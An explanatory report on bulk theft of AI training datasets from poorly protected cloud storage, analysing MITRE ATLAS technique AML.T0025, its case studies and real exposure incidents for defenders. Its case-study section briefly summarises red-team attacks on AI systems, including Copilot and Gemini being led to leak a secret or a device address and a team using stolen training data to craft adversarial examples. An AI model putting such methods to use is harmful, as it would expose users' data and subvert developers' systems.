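# Bulk theft of AI training datasets from poorly protected storage, and the MITRE ATLAS technique AML.T0025

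## Training datasets, where they are stored and what counts as theft

A training dataset is the collection of examples, labels and human feedback that a developer uses to train an AI model or to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on narrower material. A language model's dataset may include web pages, books and pairs of answers that people have ranked. A medical model's may include scans, each labeled with a doctor's finding. Developers commonly keep these files in an object store, a cloud service that stores each file as an object in a named container called a bucket. Each bucket has its own access rules. Someone who gets past those rules can copy the files and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice.

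In computer security, exfiltration means copying data out of its owner's control without authorisation. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacker behaviour in ATT&CK, which covers computer systems in general, and ATLAS, which covers AI systems. Both sort behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. ATLAS lists the theft of datasets under the technique AML.T0025, "Exfiltration via Cyber Means". In ATLAS, the term "AI artifact" covers datasets, models and the records produced when a model is used.

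### One dataset and its copies

Suppose a firm wants a model that finds fractures in X-rays, and hospitals supply it with images and the radiologists' written reports. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, call the first step ingestion. Software fetches the raw data, routes it and writes it to storage, along with a record of when each item arrived and where it came from. The hospitals keep their originals, so there are two copies from the start.

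Next, a program cleans the data by removing unreadable images and duplicates, then splits the rest into a training set and smaller sets for validation and testing. The output is a new collection of files, and the raw files stay in storage until somebody deletes them. If the cleaning also removed patients' names, the raw files are more sensitive than the cleaned ones.

Annotators, who may work for an outside contractor, then mark the fractures. How many copies this makes depends on the labelling tool's settings. Label Studio's *Sync data from external storage* describes two ways of loading work into Label Studio, a widely used tool. Under the "Files" setting, the tool keeps only a reference to each image. When an annotator opens a task, their browser loads the image from the bucket, by default through a signed link, which is a web address that lets anyone who has it read the file until the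 link expires. Under the "Tasks" setting, the tool reads task files from the bucket and saves their text in its own database. In the X-ray project, the images could therefore stay in the bucket while the written reports are also copied into the database. The finished annotations can also be stored in two places, the tool's database and a storage location the owner chooses.

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, divide data handling into six stages, starting a new one wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they can reach or how they reach it. Annotation is a separate stage because, unlike the automated steps, it involves people working directly with the data. The paper mostly discusses annotators who corrupt labels, but an annotator who can open the files can usually copy them too.

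After labeling, the firm may freeze a version of the dataset so that it can repeat a training run later. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS record a snapshot, an unchangeable reference to the dataset at one moment. A snapshot need not duplicate every file, but it can keep old files in storage, so a scan removed from the current version may survive in last year's. Engineers also make less orderly copies when they load a sample into a notebook (an interactive document for running code and viewing the results) to look at the data. These samples sit on laptops or shared servers, where they are easy to forget.

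Training can produce the largest copy of all. SageMaker is a managed training service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Setting up training jobs to access datasets*, its default mode downloads the full dataset to the training machine before training starts, so the machine needs enough disk space for all of it. A developer can instead stream files from the bucket as the training program reads them, which avoids the complete local copy, or attach a shared file system. One such system, Amazon EFS, must already contain the data before training begins, so a firm that keeps its data in buckets has to make another copy.

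Backups can duplicate any of these copies, and a retired disk may still hold one. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries advise owners to erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them. The dataset also keeps growing after the model is released. Cesarano and Monperrus describe pipelines that collect users' requests, the model's outputs and users' ratings for further training. The agencies want developers to protect this data to the same standard as the original training data. For the X-ray firm, this data would include new patients' scans.

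Access rules apply to a storage location and do not follow the files when they are copied. A strict policy on a bucket does not protect copies on a training machine's disk, in the labelling database or on a laptop. One organisation may not control all these locations, because most production systems combine the developer's own infrastructure with outside services, as Cesarano and Monperrus observe. Batzolis and colleagues mapped the main American, European and international AI governance frameworks onto the life cycle of a model. They found that regulatory visibility is lowest when data is chosen, and that documentation and logging requirements cluster around the finished system.

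### How a store answers a request

Every read from an object store starts as a request over the network, and the service runs several checks before it returns any data. Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Data Security*, distinguish authentication, which verifies the identity of a person, program or device, from authorisation, which grants or denies it access. Authentication relies on a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of identity. Programs have credentials too, and a training job uses one to read its bucket. Roy and colleagues add that authorisation generally, but not always, follows authentication. A store can also serve a requester who has not proved their identity.

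Authorisation depends on access policies, written rules that say who may do what to which files. According to AWS (2025), the service denies every request by default, except those of the account's root user, who has full access. Other requests need an explicit permission, and an explicit prohibition overrides any permission. For most resources inside a single account, one permission is enough, either in the policy attached to the requester or in the one attached to the resource. A requester from a different account needs permission in both. If an administrator lets a training job read every bucket in its own account, the job can therefore read the X-rays even if that bucket's policy doesn't mention the job, and so can a thief who steals the job's credential.

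According to AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request*, S3, Amazon's object store, first checks the policies of the requester's account, then those of the bucket's owner and, for a single file, those of the file's owner. S3 skips the first check for anonymous requests because the requester has no account. If the bucket's policy allows access to everyone, no other policy can block an anonymous request.

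A network rule restricts where requests may come from. A storage account in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, accepts connections from any network by default, according to the company's *Describe Azure Storage network security controls*. Once the owner sets network rules, the firewall blocks every source not listed in them. Azure checks these rules before credentials, so a thief with a stolen password still can't connect from an unlisted network. The rules apply only to the account's public endpoint. Traffic through a private endpoint, a separate connection from inside the owner's own network, bypasses the firewall, and an intruder who already controls a machine on that network may be able to use that endpoint.

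Signed links are unusual in this scheme because the address itself authorises the request. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains that it contains all the information the service needs to do so. The holder presents no other credential, and the service does not check the holder's identity. Azure checks its network rules first, but in an account with the default settings, having the link is enough.

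The remaining check is encryption. Since 5 January 2023, Amazon has automatically encrypted every new upload to S3 with keys that S3 manages. This doesn't stop anyone who has permission to read a file, because S3 decrypts it before sending it. An owner who wants a separate barrier can choose a customer-managed key, which requires its own permission in addition to permission to read the storage. In this method, called envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the file and the owner's key encrypts the data key. When a request arrives, S3 sends the encrypted data key to AWS's key service, which decrypts it and returns it so that S3 can decrypt the file. According to AWS, a requester without permission to decrypt with the owner's key gets nothing, even if the bucket's policy allows the read.

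A successful read may not leave a trace. A data-access log, which is separate from a log of changes to settings, records each read or write of a stored object, but on AWS the owner has to switch it on. Egress is traffic that leaves a network, account or storage service, and an owner can limit or measure it separately from the checks above.

### Why anyone would take a dataset

The most obvious motive for theft is that good data is expensive to make. Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data for AI laboratories, suffered a breach in spring 2026, and its data then went on sale, allegedly for $1 million. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer would have paid less than the company spends on contractors in a day. This comparison assumes that the stolen files included a good share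 of the expert data, which Kannegieter says is unclear.

Other thieves want the personal information in the data. Criminals buy medical reports, chat logs and identity documents whether or not anyone trains a model on them. Records about the people who made the dataset can be as useful to thieves as its contents. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Mercor breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

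A thief can extort a dataset's owner without finding a buyer, as long as the owner fears publication. Owners fear it partly because they could lose customers. Meta, for example, paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the stolen files might reveal how AI laboratories develop their products.

A dataset is also evidence of where its contents came from. An engineer can use its ingestion records to trace an image to its source, and a rights holder, journalist or rival who obtained those records could do the same. Some developers would rather keep their sources private, though this motive is easier to infer than to document.

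Finally, a stolen dataset can help someone prepare an attack on the model trained on it. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes adversarial examples, which are inputs with small calculated changes that cause a model to give a wrong answer. An attacker who has the training data can train a substitute model and test such inputs on it without sending suspicious queries to the developer's model.

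### What counts as theft

This section covers copying stored files without permission. People often confuse this with recovering training data from a finished model, which needs no access to the storage. Mo and colleagues rank attacks of the second kind by how much they reveal. Data reconstruction, the most damaging, rebuilds original examples from the model or from the numerical updates that training produces. Attribute inference recovers a private property of the people in the data. Membership inference, the mildest, shows only whether a particular record was in the training set. A bucket policy can't prevent any of these, because the attacker works on the model. Distillation, which trains a new model on an older model's answers, also leaves the stored dataset untouched. Someone who copies the files, by contrast, gets every example exactly, with its label, including material that the developer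 collected but never used.

Downloading a dataset that its makers published on purpose is not theft in this sense either. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) traces the parties behind one such dataset, CommonPool. The non-profit Common Crawl archived the web pages. A curator then selected and formatted material from the archive and marked which images contained faces. The platform Hugging Face hosts the result for anyone to download. Such a dataset can still violate the privacy of the people in it, but downloading it does not take the files out of their owner's control, because the distributor meant to share them.

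Reports of data incidents tend to be unclear about how much is known, so the terms need fixed definitions. An exposure means that outsiders could have read the data, whether or not anyone did. A researcher who finds an open storage bucket, for example, has found an exposure. If the owner kept no data-access log, it may be impossible to establish later whether anyone copied the files.

In a claimed theft, only the attacker says that the data was copied. Attackers have reason to exaggerate, since they can charge more for a larger dataset, though some of their claims prove true. A confirmed theft is backed by a statement from the victim or an investigator, or by a court record. An incident can be partly confirmed and partly claimed. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, but the published inventory of stolen files came from court filings and the hackers. The breach is therefore confirmed,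 but the theft of training data is only claimed.

Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for running AI models, gave a fuller account of its own losses in November 2026. The company said that intruders had reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and gained access to datasets and billing records (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The case counts as confirmed because the victim itself reported the theft of AI-specific data.

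## What AML.T0025 says and how MITRE applies it

Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), the data file behind ATLAS, describes AML.T0025 in two sentences. According to the first, attackers may use "traditional cyber means" to steal AI artifacts or other information that serves their goals. The second refers the reader to ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic.

MITRE does not define "traditional cyber means", but the contrast is with techniques that extract information from a model by using it. Copying a storage bucket over the internet and uploading files from a hacked laptop are both traditional in this sense. The description doesn't mention training datasets, and covers them only because a dataset is one kind of AI artifact.

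### The fields of the entry

ATLAS divides some techniques into sub-techniques, which are narrower forms with their own numbers. AML.T0002, for example, which covers artifacts that are already public, has separate sub-techniques for datasets, models and AI agent configuration files. AML.T0025 has no sub-techniques, so stealing a dataset has the same number as stealing a model or a password.

The platform field gives the kind of system a technique applies to. Its four values are predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and "Enterprise", which appears to mean an organisation's ordinary computers and networks. MITRE gives AML.T0025 only the "Enterprise" value. This is reasonable, since a thief copies a storage bucket of X-rays in the same way whatever model the firm trains on them. But AML.T0035, the technique for gathering AI artifacts before a theft, has the three AI values and not "Enterprise".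 A defender who filters the catalogue for generative AI will therefore see AML.T0035 but miss AML.T0025.

ATLAS rates a technique's maturity, meaning how far it has moved beyond theory, as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". AML.T0025 is rated "Realized", which insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, a page on a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS entries, defines as observed in real-world attacks on AI systems. The rating applies to the whole technique, which covers any information an attacker might want, so one real theft of passwords from an AI developer's machine could justify it. A general rating can reveal little about particular cases. The neighbouring technique AML.T0024, for example, is also "Realized", but two of its three sub-techniques are only "Feasible".

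MITRE created the entry on 13 May 2021 and last modified it on 27 May 2026. Most other techniques in the file have the same modification date, which suggests a batch edit rather than a review of this entry.

Many ATLAS techniques with an ATT&CK counterpart include a machine-readable reference to it, but AML.T0025 does not. It has only the link in its description, which leads to a whole tactic rather than a specific technique, so a program that pairs the two catalogues technique by technique will find no match for it.

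### Neighbouring techniques

If an intruder gets into the network of the X-ray firm from the previous section, finding and gathering the scans in its training data is AML.T0035, "AI Artifact Collection", which belongs to the Collection tactic. Sending them out is AML.T0025, which belongs to Exfiltration. This division suits an intruder who assembles files on a machine inside the network and uploads them later. It fits an object store less well, because a thief with a working credential can read the bucket directly from outside, so each request both collects a file and sends it out.

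The radiologists' reports might instead fall under AML.T0036, "Data from Information Repositories", which covers tools for storing and sharing information, including databases such as SQL Server and document systems such as SharePoint. The labelling tool's database fits this description, but it also holds part of a training dataset, so AML.T0035 would fit equally well.

AML.T0002, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", comes much earlier in an attack. MITRE places it under Resource Development, the tactic in which attackers assemble what they will need. It covers searches of public sources, including cloud storage. If an owner opens a bucket by mistake, its contents are public in the sense that anyone can read them, but the owner never meant to share them. An analyst could defend either AML.T0002 or AML.T0025 in that case.

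MITRE's treatment of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, does not settle the matter. A security researcher reached the company's cloud storage with credentials found in its private code repository. MITRE maps the access to storage to AML.T0036 and the possible download of training data to AML.T0002, but does not use AML.T0025. AML.T0002 has "Public" in its name, which seems wrong for data that required a credential to reach. MITRE may have left out exfiltration because nobody is known to have taken the data, and it writes only that adversaries "could have downloaded" it, but it applies AML.T0025 to other cases in which the theft was equally hypothetical.

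MITRE lists no exfiltration step in another case of large-scale copying. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which are stores of packaged software, and downloaded several terabytes from them. The packages contained 1,453 different AI models. MITRE files the download under Initial Access, the tactic for getting into a system. A search of ATLAS for AML.T0025 would miss both this case and Clearview.

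AML.T0024, "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", is easier to distinguish from AML.T0025. An inference API is the interface through which other programs send inputs to a model and receive its answers. The technique covers membership inference, data reconstruction and copying a model through its answers, none of which involves access to the stored dataset. ATLAS has six exfiltration techniques, not counting sub-techniques. AML.T0025 is the only one that does not depend on a model's output or an AI agent's tools, so in practice it covers all other exfiltration.

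### The Azure exercise

Case study AML.CS0010 is the clearest example in ATLAS of a stolen training dataset. It describes a red-team exercise against a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A red team looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. MITRE breaks the exercise into eight steps.

The team gathered information about the model it wanted to attack, then entered the network with a valid account. There it found the model file and "the necessary training data", a step MITRE classifies as AML.T0035. In the fourth step, AML.T0025, the team exfiltrated the model and the data "via traditional means".

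The team then used the material it had taken to create adversarial examples offline, with full access to the model, a method called white-box optimisation. An attacker who holds the model can calculate which changes to an input will change the output, while one who can only send queries has to find them by trial and error. MITRE rates examples made by white-box optimisation as the most effective against that model.

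The team then returned to the live service through an exposed API. It submitted its examples to check that they worked on the production system, then replayed them to carry out the attack. According to MITRE, the team accomplished its goals.

The theft was therefore preparation for a later part of the attack. Once the files had left, the owner could no longer observe the team's preparations. The next visible sign was a set of queries to the API, and MITRE warns in its general description of this kind of testing that an attacker may need very few of them. The owner's best chance to interrupt the attack was therefore before or during the fourth step.

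The case is limited as evidence about datasets because the ATLAS description omits the size of the training data, how it left the network and whether the transfer set off an alarm. The description also doesn't separate the value of the data from that of the model. White-box optimisation requires the model, and the training data probably helped by supplying realistic inputs to alter. The exercise shows that people with a valid account could remove a training dataset from a real company's network, but not how hard this was.

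### The eleven case studies

ATLAS links AML.T0025 to eleven case studies. Based on the steps MITRE describes, the table divides them into exercises, in which researchers or a red team tested or demonstrated an attack, and incidents, which involved real attackers or their malware.

| Case | Target or method | Type | What left under AML.T0025 | Training data taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS0010 | Azure service | Exercise | A model and its training data | Yes |
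| CS0015 | Malicious package installed with PyTorch, a toolkit for building models | Incident | System details, keys and files from users' home directories | Not reported |
| CS0018 | Malicious notebook on Google Colab | Exercise | Possibly the contents of a user's Google Drive | No |
| CS0023 | Open clusters running Ray, software for spreading AI work across machines (ShadowRay) | Incident | Possibly AI artifacts and credentials | Not reported |
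| CS0027 | Fake company account on Hugging Face | Exercise | Possibly credentials | No |
| CS0043 | Skynet malware | Incident | Nothing, because the transfer failed | No |
| CS0044 | LAMEHUG malware | Incident | System details and users' files | Not reported |
| CS0048 | Exposed control panels of ClawdBot, an AI agent | Exercise | Possibly chat histories and shared files | No |
| CS0058 | Google Photos app | Exercise | Model files | No |
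| CS0059 | Microsoft Copilot | Exercise | A secret from a user's business data | No |
| CS0063 | Google Gemini | Exercise | A device's IP address | No |

Seven of the eleven are exercises and four are incidents. Only the Azure exercise includes a statement that someone took training data, and the owner had agreed to that attack.

MITRE counts very different things as exfiltration, from a single network address to a complete dataset. In the Gemini exercise, researchers made Google's assistant open a web page they controlled, and the page received the network address of the victim's device. MITRE records this as AML.T0025 because the address gives an approximate location. In the Google Photos exercise, researchers extracted models from the app, which Google distributes to its users.

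In four of the cases, the theft is only a possibility. The researcher who set up the fake Hugging Face account searched a victim's environment for credentials, which "could be exfiltrated" through software already planted there. MITRE uses similar wording for the ClawdBot and Colab cases. In the ShadowRay case, investigators found signs that intruders had taken control of some clusters, but the account describes only what those intruders could remove. Skynet's author did try to steal files, but the malware only printed them on the victim's own machine.

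That leaves two incidents in which data reached an attacker. The first is the PyTorch compromise of December 2022. A malicious package had the same name as one that PyTorch's nightly build required, and users' machines installed it in place of the real one. It gathered details of the system, the user's folder of SSH keys and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, then sent them out in encrypted DNS queries. Engineers leave samples of training data in such directories, so the stolen files may have included some, though MITRE doesn't report any.

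The second is LAMEHUG, which the hacking group APT28 emailed from a compromised official account. The malware searched victims' documents, desktop and downloads folders and sent files to the attackers' servers. The AI in this case was the attackers' tool, a language model that wrote the commands LAMEHUG ran. Nothing in the case suggests the victims were developing AI.

The "Realized" rating is therefore correct for AML.T0025 as MITRE defines it, but none of the eleven case studies contains a confirmed theft of a training dataset by a real attacker. Such thefts may still happen. The case studies don't include the Mercor breach, although it took place some months before the release, and Fireworks disclosed its losses some months after the release. ATLAS is a collection of instructive examples, so the number of cases can't be used to estimate how often anything occurs.

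### The mitigations

ATLAS links each countermeasure, which it calls a mitigation, to the techniques it helps against. The only mitigation linked to AML.T0025 is AML.M0005, access control for stored models and data. The full explanation given for the link is "Access controls can prevent exfiltration."

This advice needs some refinement, because the Azure team had a valid account. Under AML.T0012, the technique for using valid accounts, MITRE lists the same mitigation with a recommendation to restrict training data to approved identities, so that a compromised account exposes only what it has explicit permission to reach. If the Azure team's account had lacked permission to read the training data, the team would have needed another way to get it. This recommendation does not appear under AML.T0025.

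MITRE links its encryption mitigation, AML.M0012, to the collection of AI artifacts but not to their exfiltration. This looks more like an oversight than a deliberate distinction, because encryption has the same effect on both. It doesn't stop an intruder from gathering or sending the files, but it makes them useless to a thief who lacks the key.

The omission of telemetry logging (AML.M0024) from AML.T0025's mitigations is easier to justify. Telemetry logging covers queries to models and the actions of AI agents. MITRE links it to AML.T0024, where it can help a defender notice that sensitive data has left through a model's answers. A log of chatbot queries wouldn't show someone copying a storage bucket. A data-access log would, but MITRE doesn't link AML.T0025 to data-access logging or to any limit on outbound data transfers.

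MITRE lists more mitigations for some other techniques. AML.T0035 and AML.T0024 have four each, and AML.T0086, in which an attacker uses an AI agent's own tools to send data out, has eight.

### A gap or a sensible deferral

The argument for keeping AML.T0025 short is that a training dataset crosses a network in the same way as any other file, and ATT&CK has described such transfers in detail for years. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol* mentions that services including Amazon's S3 let users download files directly through a web page or a programming interface, which is how a thief with a credential would copy a bucket.

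MITRE also updates ATT&CK's entries regularly. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2017) describes theft over the same connection that an attacker uses to control a victim's machine. It lists the operating systems affected and many of the groups and malicious programs that have used the method. MITRE last updated it on 11 September 2026, after this release of ATLAS, so a copy in ATLAS would already have been out of date. Leaving ordinary file transfer to ATT&CK lets MITRE concentrate on attacks that exist only because of AI, such as those that exploit agents.

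One objection is that the pointer leads to a whole tactic, and the reader must work out which parts matter. The techniques MITRE lists there include sending data over Bluetooth and carrying it out on a removable drive. These are risks for a laptop holding a sample of the data, but they are irrelevant to a storage bucket in a distant data centre. A developer who wants to know where copies of a training dataset accumulate, or what an annotation contractor can access, also needs guidance written for AI.

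A second objection is that ATLAS has no sub-technique for datasets, so nobody can use it to separate the theft of training data from the theft of a password. A search by technique also misses relevant cases because of how MITRE treats Clearview and the container registries. ATT&CK can't fix this, because it doesn't classify thefts by whether the files were training data.

Deferring to ATT&CK makes sense for the mechanics of transfer. ATT&CK's technique pages also list mitigations, so a defender who follows the reference will find more than access control. The weakness is in classification, and MITRE could correct much of it without copying anything from ATT&CK. MITRE already divides public artifacts into datasets, models and agent configurations under AML.T0002. Dividing AML.T0025 the same way would let analysts find and count thefts of training data. MITRE could also add a one-line link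 to encryption as a mitigation.

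## Stores left open to anyone

Outsiders can sometimes read a dataset without breaking in, because the owner's settings allow it. The usual causes are a public bucket policy, a database with no password, a signed link that gives access to too much, and a machine-learning tool with no login. Most of what researchers found in the known cases was not training data, but the same settings would have exposed a training dataset too.

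### Public buckets

Developers make some buckets public on purpose, for instance to publish a dataset. But loosening the policy on a private bucket for one task can expose other files if no one checks what else the change has opened. WotNot, which makes AI chatbots for businesses, left 346,000 files readable in this way, including passports and medical records. WotNot said it had changed the bucket's policies "to accommodate a specific use case" and had failed to verify who could reach the files afterwards, according to Bitdefender's *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*. The news site Cybernews emailed the company repeatedly, and WotNot took more than two months to close the bucket. The files belonged to customers on its free tier and were not training data.

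In October 2026, Cybernews reported a much larger exposure at 302.ai, which gives customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that anyone could read 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 TB, in an Azure bucket that 302.ai owned. Images, video and audio took up about 22.3 TB, or 98% of the total. The rest included more than 144,000 chat logs and 26,000 ZIP archives of conversations and attached files. Some users had typed in their home addresses and dates of birth.

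None of this was a training dataset as Tech Times UK describes it, though a developer could fine-tune a model on the chat logs.

302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers thought the bucket had probably become public by accident but weren't certain, and Tech Times UK doesn't give the date the exposure began. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied anything, so the case counts as an exposure. That doesn't rule out copying, because outsiders can't see a bucket's access records.

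Cloud providers have made this mistake harder to make. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new S3 buckets by default, so an owner who wants a public bucket must first remove the block. Azure likewise turns off anonymous access in new storage accounts. These defaults do not change older buckets, but an administrator can block public access for a whole AWS account, which overrides any public policy on any bucket in it. If the X-ray firm did this and an engineer made one bucket public for a demonstration, strangers could not get in unless an administrator lifted the block.

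An account-wide block also cuts off datasets that a firm means to publish, unless the firm moves them to a separate account. The block covers only anonymous requests to the object store, so it doesn't protect a database that the firm runs on a rented machine, or stop someone from using a signed link, which carries its own permission.

### Databases without a password

Veritone sells AI software to American police forces and government agencies, which use it to redact documents and analyse video. The company kept some of its data in Elasticsearch, a program for storing and searching very large collections. A company normally sets up such a database for its own software to query. If the machine has a public address and nobody has turned on the password check, anyone who connects can query it.

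UpGuard's *Veritone AI* (2024) describes two Veritone servers that were left open to anyone. UpGuard, a security company that scans the internet for exposed data, found one on 23 March 2024, with 162 GB in 464 million documents. The next day it found the other, with 390 GB in more than 1.2 billion documents.

UpGuard reports that Veritone's servers held AI training datasets whose records included a score, a source and a timestamp. It doesn't give the datasets' size, and its analysts examined only a small sample, so training data's share of the exposed data is unknown. The servers also held employee records, system logs, details of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, and links to police body-camera video. Some logs contained access tokens and plain-text passwords, which an intruder could have tried on Veritone's other systems.

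UpGuard warned Veritone on 24 March. Veritone replied two days later, suggesting an outside bug bounty programme (a scheme for reporting security flaws), and secured the servers by 30 March. According to Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024), nobody outside the company knows how long the servers had been open before UpGuard found them. Neither UpGuard nor Axios reports any sign that someone else copied the data, so this too is an exposure.

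Axios adds that Elasticsearch does not require authentication by default, which was true of older versions. The developer turned security on by default in version 8.0, two years before UpGuard found the servers, but the change did not protect machines still running older versions. UpGuard does not say which version Veritone used.

Both servers ran in the part of Azure that Microsoft reserves for American government work, and Veritone said it had passed a stringent security audit to operate there, but the data was still exposed. A cloud provider secures the machines it rents out, while the customer configures the software on them. Greg Pollock of UpGuard told Axios that Microsoft probably wasn't involved in administering the database.

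Requiring a login gives little protection if anyone can create an account. Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app, used Google's Firebase, a service that provides storage and logins for mobile apps. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Firebase's default settings make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and that such users could reach the app's storage. An independent researcher reported having access to 300 million private chat messages from more than 25 million people, though these were not a training dataset.

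Other AI companies have left similar material open. *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the cloud security company Wiz found the exposed data at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *Massive data leak from AI development company exposes almost 14 million records* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Vibetech gathered data from various earlier breaches and then accidentally put the records online, again exposing people whose data had already leaked.

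The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) reports that researchers at Legit Security found hundreds of open language-model servers and vector databases, and that the owners have since secured most of them. A vector database stores text in a form that software can search by meaning. It usually holds documents that a model uses while answering, rather than training examples, although a firm may well keep the same documents for both.

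UpGuard recommends automatically checking each server's actual configuration, accepting connections only from approved addresses, or moving the database to an internal network. Restricting network access keeps strangers out even if someone forgets to set a password. A database that holds training data still needs a password, in case an intruder is already inside the network.

### A signed link to a whole account

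Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 TB of private files while sharing code and models for image recognition on GitHub. They told readers to download the model files through a signed link to an Azure storage account. The link only needed to let people read those files, but it let anyone who had it read, overwrite or delete everything in the account, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Wiz found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage.

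It is doubtful that this was a leak of training data, although people often cite it as one. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft identifies a private training dataset among the 38 TB. The private files included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz describes the published material as training data in its summary but as models in its detailed account, and Microsoft (2023) also refers to models.

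Microsoft concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It did not explain why the passwords were harmless, but it described the two people as former employees, so their passwords may no longer have worked.

The link was public for almost three years. The researchers posted it on 20 July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021, but on 6 October 2021 someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft cancelled the link on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft does not say whether anyone besides Wiz had used it to read the private files.

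With permission to overwrite files, an attacker could also have replaced a model with a malicious copy for people to download. The models were in a format that can run code when a program loads them. Neither company reports that this happened. Pollock raised a similar concern that an intruder might have altered Veritone's training data as well as read it.

Microsoft's storage account was already private, so a block on public access would not have helped. Administrators also had little chance of noticing the link. A user creates this type of link on their own computer by signing it with the account's key, and Azure does not record the signing or keep a list of links. To cancel a link, the owner must replace the key, which also cancels every other link signed with it.

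Microsoft advises owners to limit each link to the fewest files and permissions needed, and to set it to expire within an hour. This works well for the labelling tool in the X-ray project, which can issue a new link whenever an annotator opens a scan. It doesn't suit a link in public instructions, which readers may follow years later. For those links, Wiz's advice to keep files for outsiders in a separate storage account is better, because even an overly broad link then exposes only what the owner meant to share.

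Wiz also recommends two types of link that are easier to control. Azure ties a "user delegation" link to the identity of the person who made it and limits it to seven days. A "service" link can depend on a policy stored on the server, which the owner can withdraw without replacing the account's key. Even a link that expires within an hour may last long enough for a stranger to copy a lot of data.

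### Tools without a login

Machine-learning teams use web-based tools to track experiments, schedule jobs and view results. The makers of some of these tools assume that only colleagues on a private network will use them, so they ship them without a login or with the login switched off. If a team runs such a tool on a machine with a public address, anyone who finds it has the same access as the team.

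Charan Akiri, a security engineer at Reddit, found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, some of them belonging to large technology companies. In 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone*, Akiri says the exposed data "can include training datasets" and sometimes the raw data behind them. That statement does not give a number of datasets, so it is safer to read the "thousands" in the headline as a count of tools.

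An open tool can also lead an attacker to data stored elsewhere. MLflow is a widely used program for recording experiments and models. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a flaw that lets outsiders without an account reach a company's internal services and cloud credentials. If one of those credentials opens the bucket with the training data, the attacker can then reach that data.

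The best-documented attacks are those on Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray runs whatever code its users submit, and by default its job interface does not check who is submitting it. Anyone who can reach the interface can therefore run code on the cluster (the machines Ray manages) and use the files and credentials available to the cluster's own jobs.

Ray's maintainers intended the interface for trusted networks. But Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, found that many ready-made setups made Ray's control panel listen on every network connection a machine had. The setup in Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, did the same. This opened the panel to the internet on any machine with a public address and no firewall.

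In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been using this opening since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. The attackers had installed programs on most of the clusters to mine cryptocurrency or keep lasting remote control.

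The evidence of theft in this campaign is strongest for credentials. Oligo saw in Ray's job history that attackers had read files of scrambled passwords. They could also reach database passwords and cloud accounts, which may have given them access to whole datasets, but Oligo does not document the theft of a training dataset.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a later campaign by different attackers, possibly active since September 2024. They also mined cryptocurrency, and they stole the credentials for a company's production database. By November 2025, Oligo's scans showed more than 200,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand during the earlier campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

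One server was connected to a shared drive with a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets, the clearest sign of AI datasets in either campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the archive would unpack to petabytes, but that would require compression of more than 4,000 to 1, which is implausible for models and most datasets. They describe the archive as exposed and do not report that anyone copied it.

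### Flaw or design choice

Security researchers reported five problems in Ray in late 2023, each listed in CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed all but the missing authentication, CVE-2023-48022. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale called the reports bugs rather than vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers* quotes the company describing the missing authentication as "a long-standing design decision based on how Ray's security boundaries are drawn".

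The reasoning is that Ray exists to run code, so the owner has to control who can reach it with firewalls and isolated networks. Only people who ignore this advice are at risk. A login would not make Ray safe for untrusted users, since anyone who logged in could still run any code.

Anyscale kept to this position after Oligo presented its evidence. Its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) referred to "misconfigured" clusters and noted that the clusters Anyscale hosts for customers have authentication enabled. Anyscale also released a tool that let users check whether their own clusters were open.

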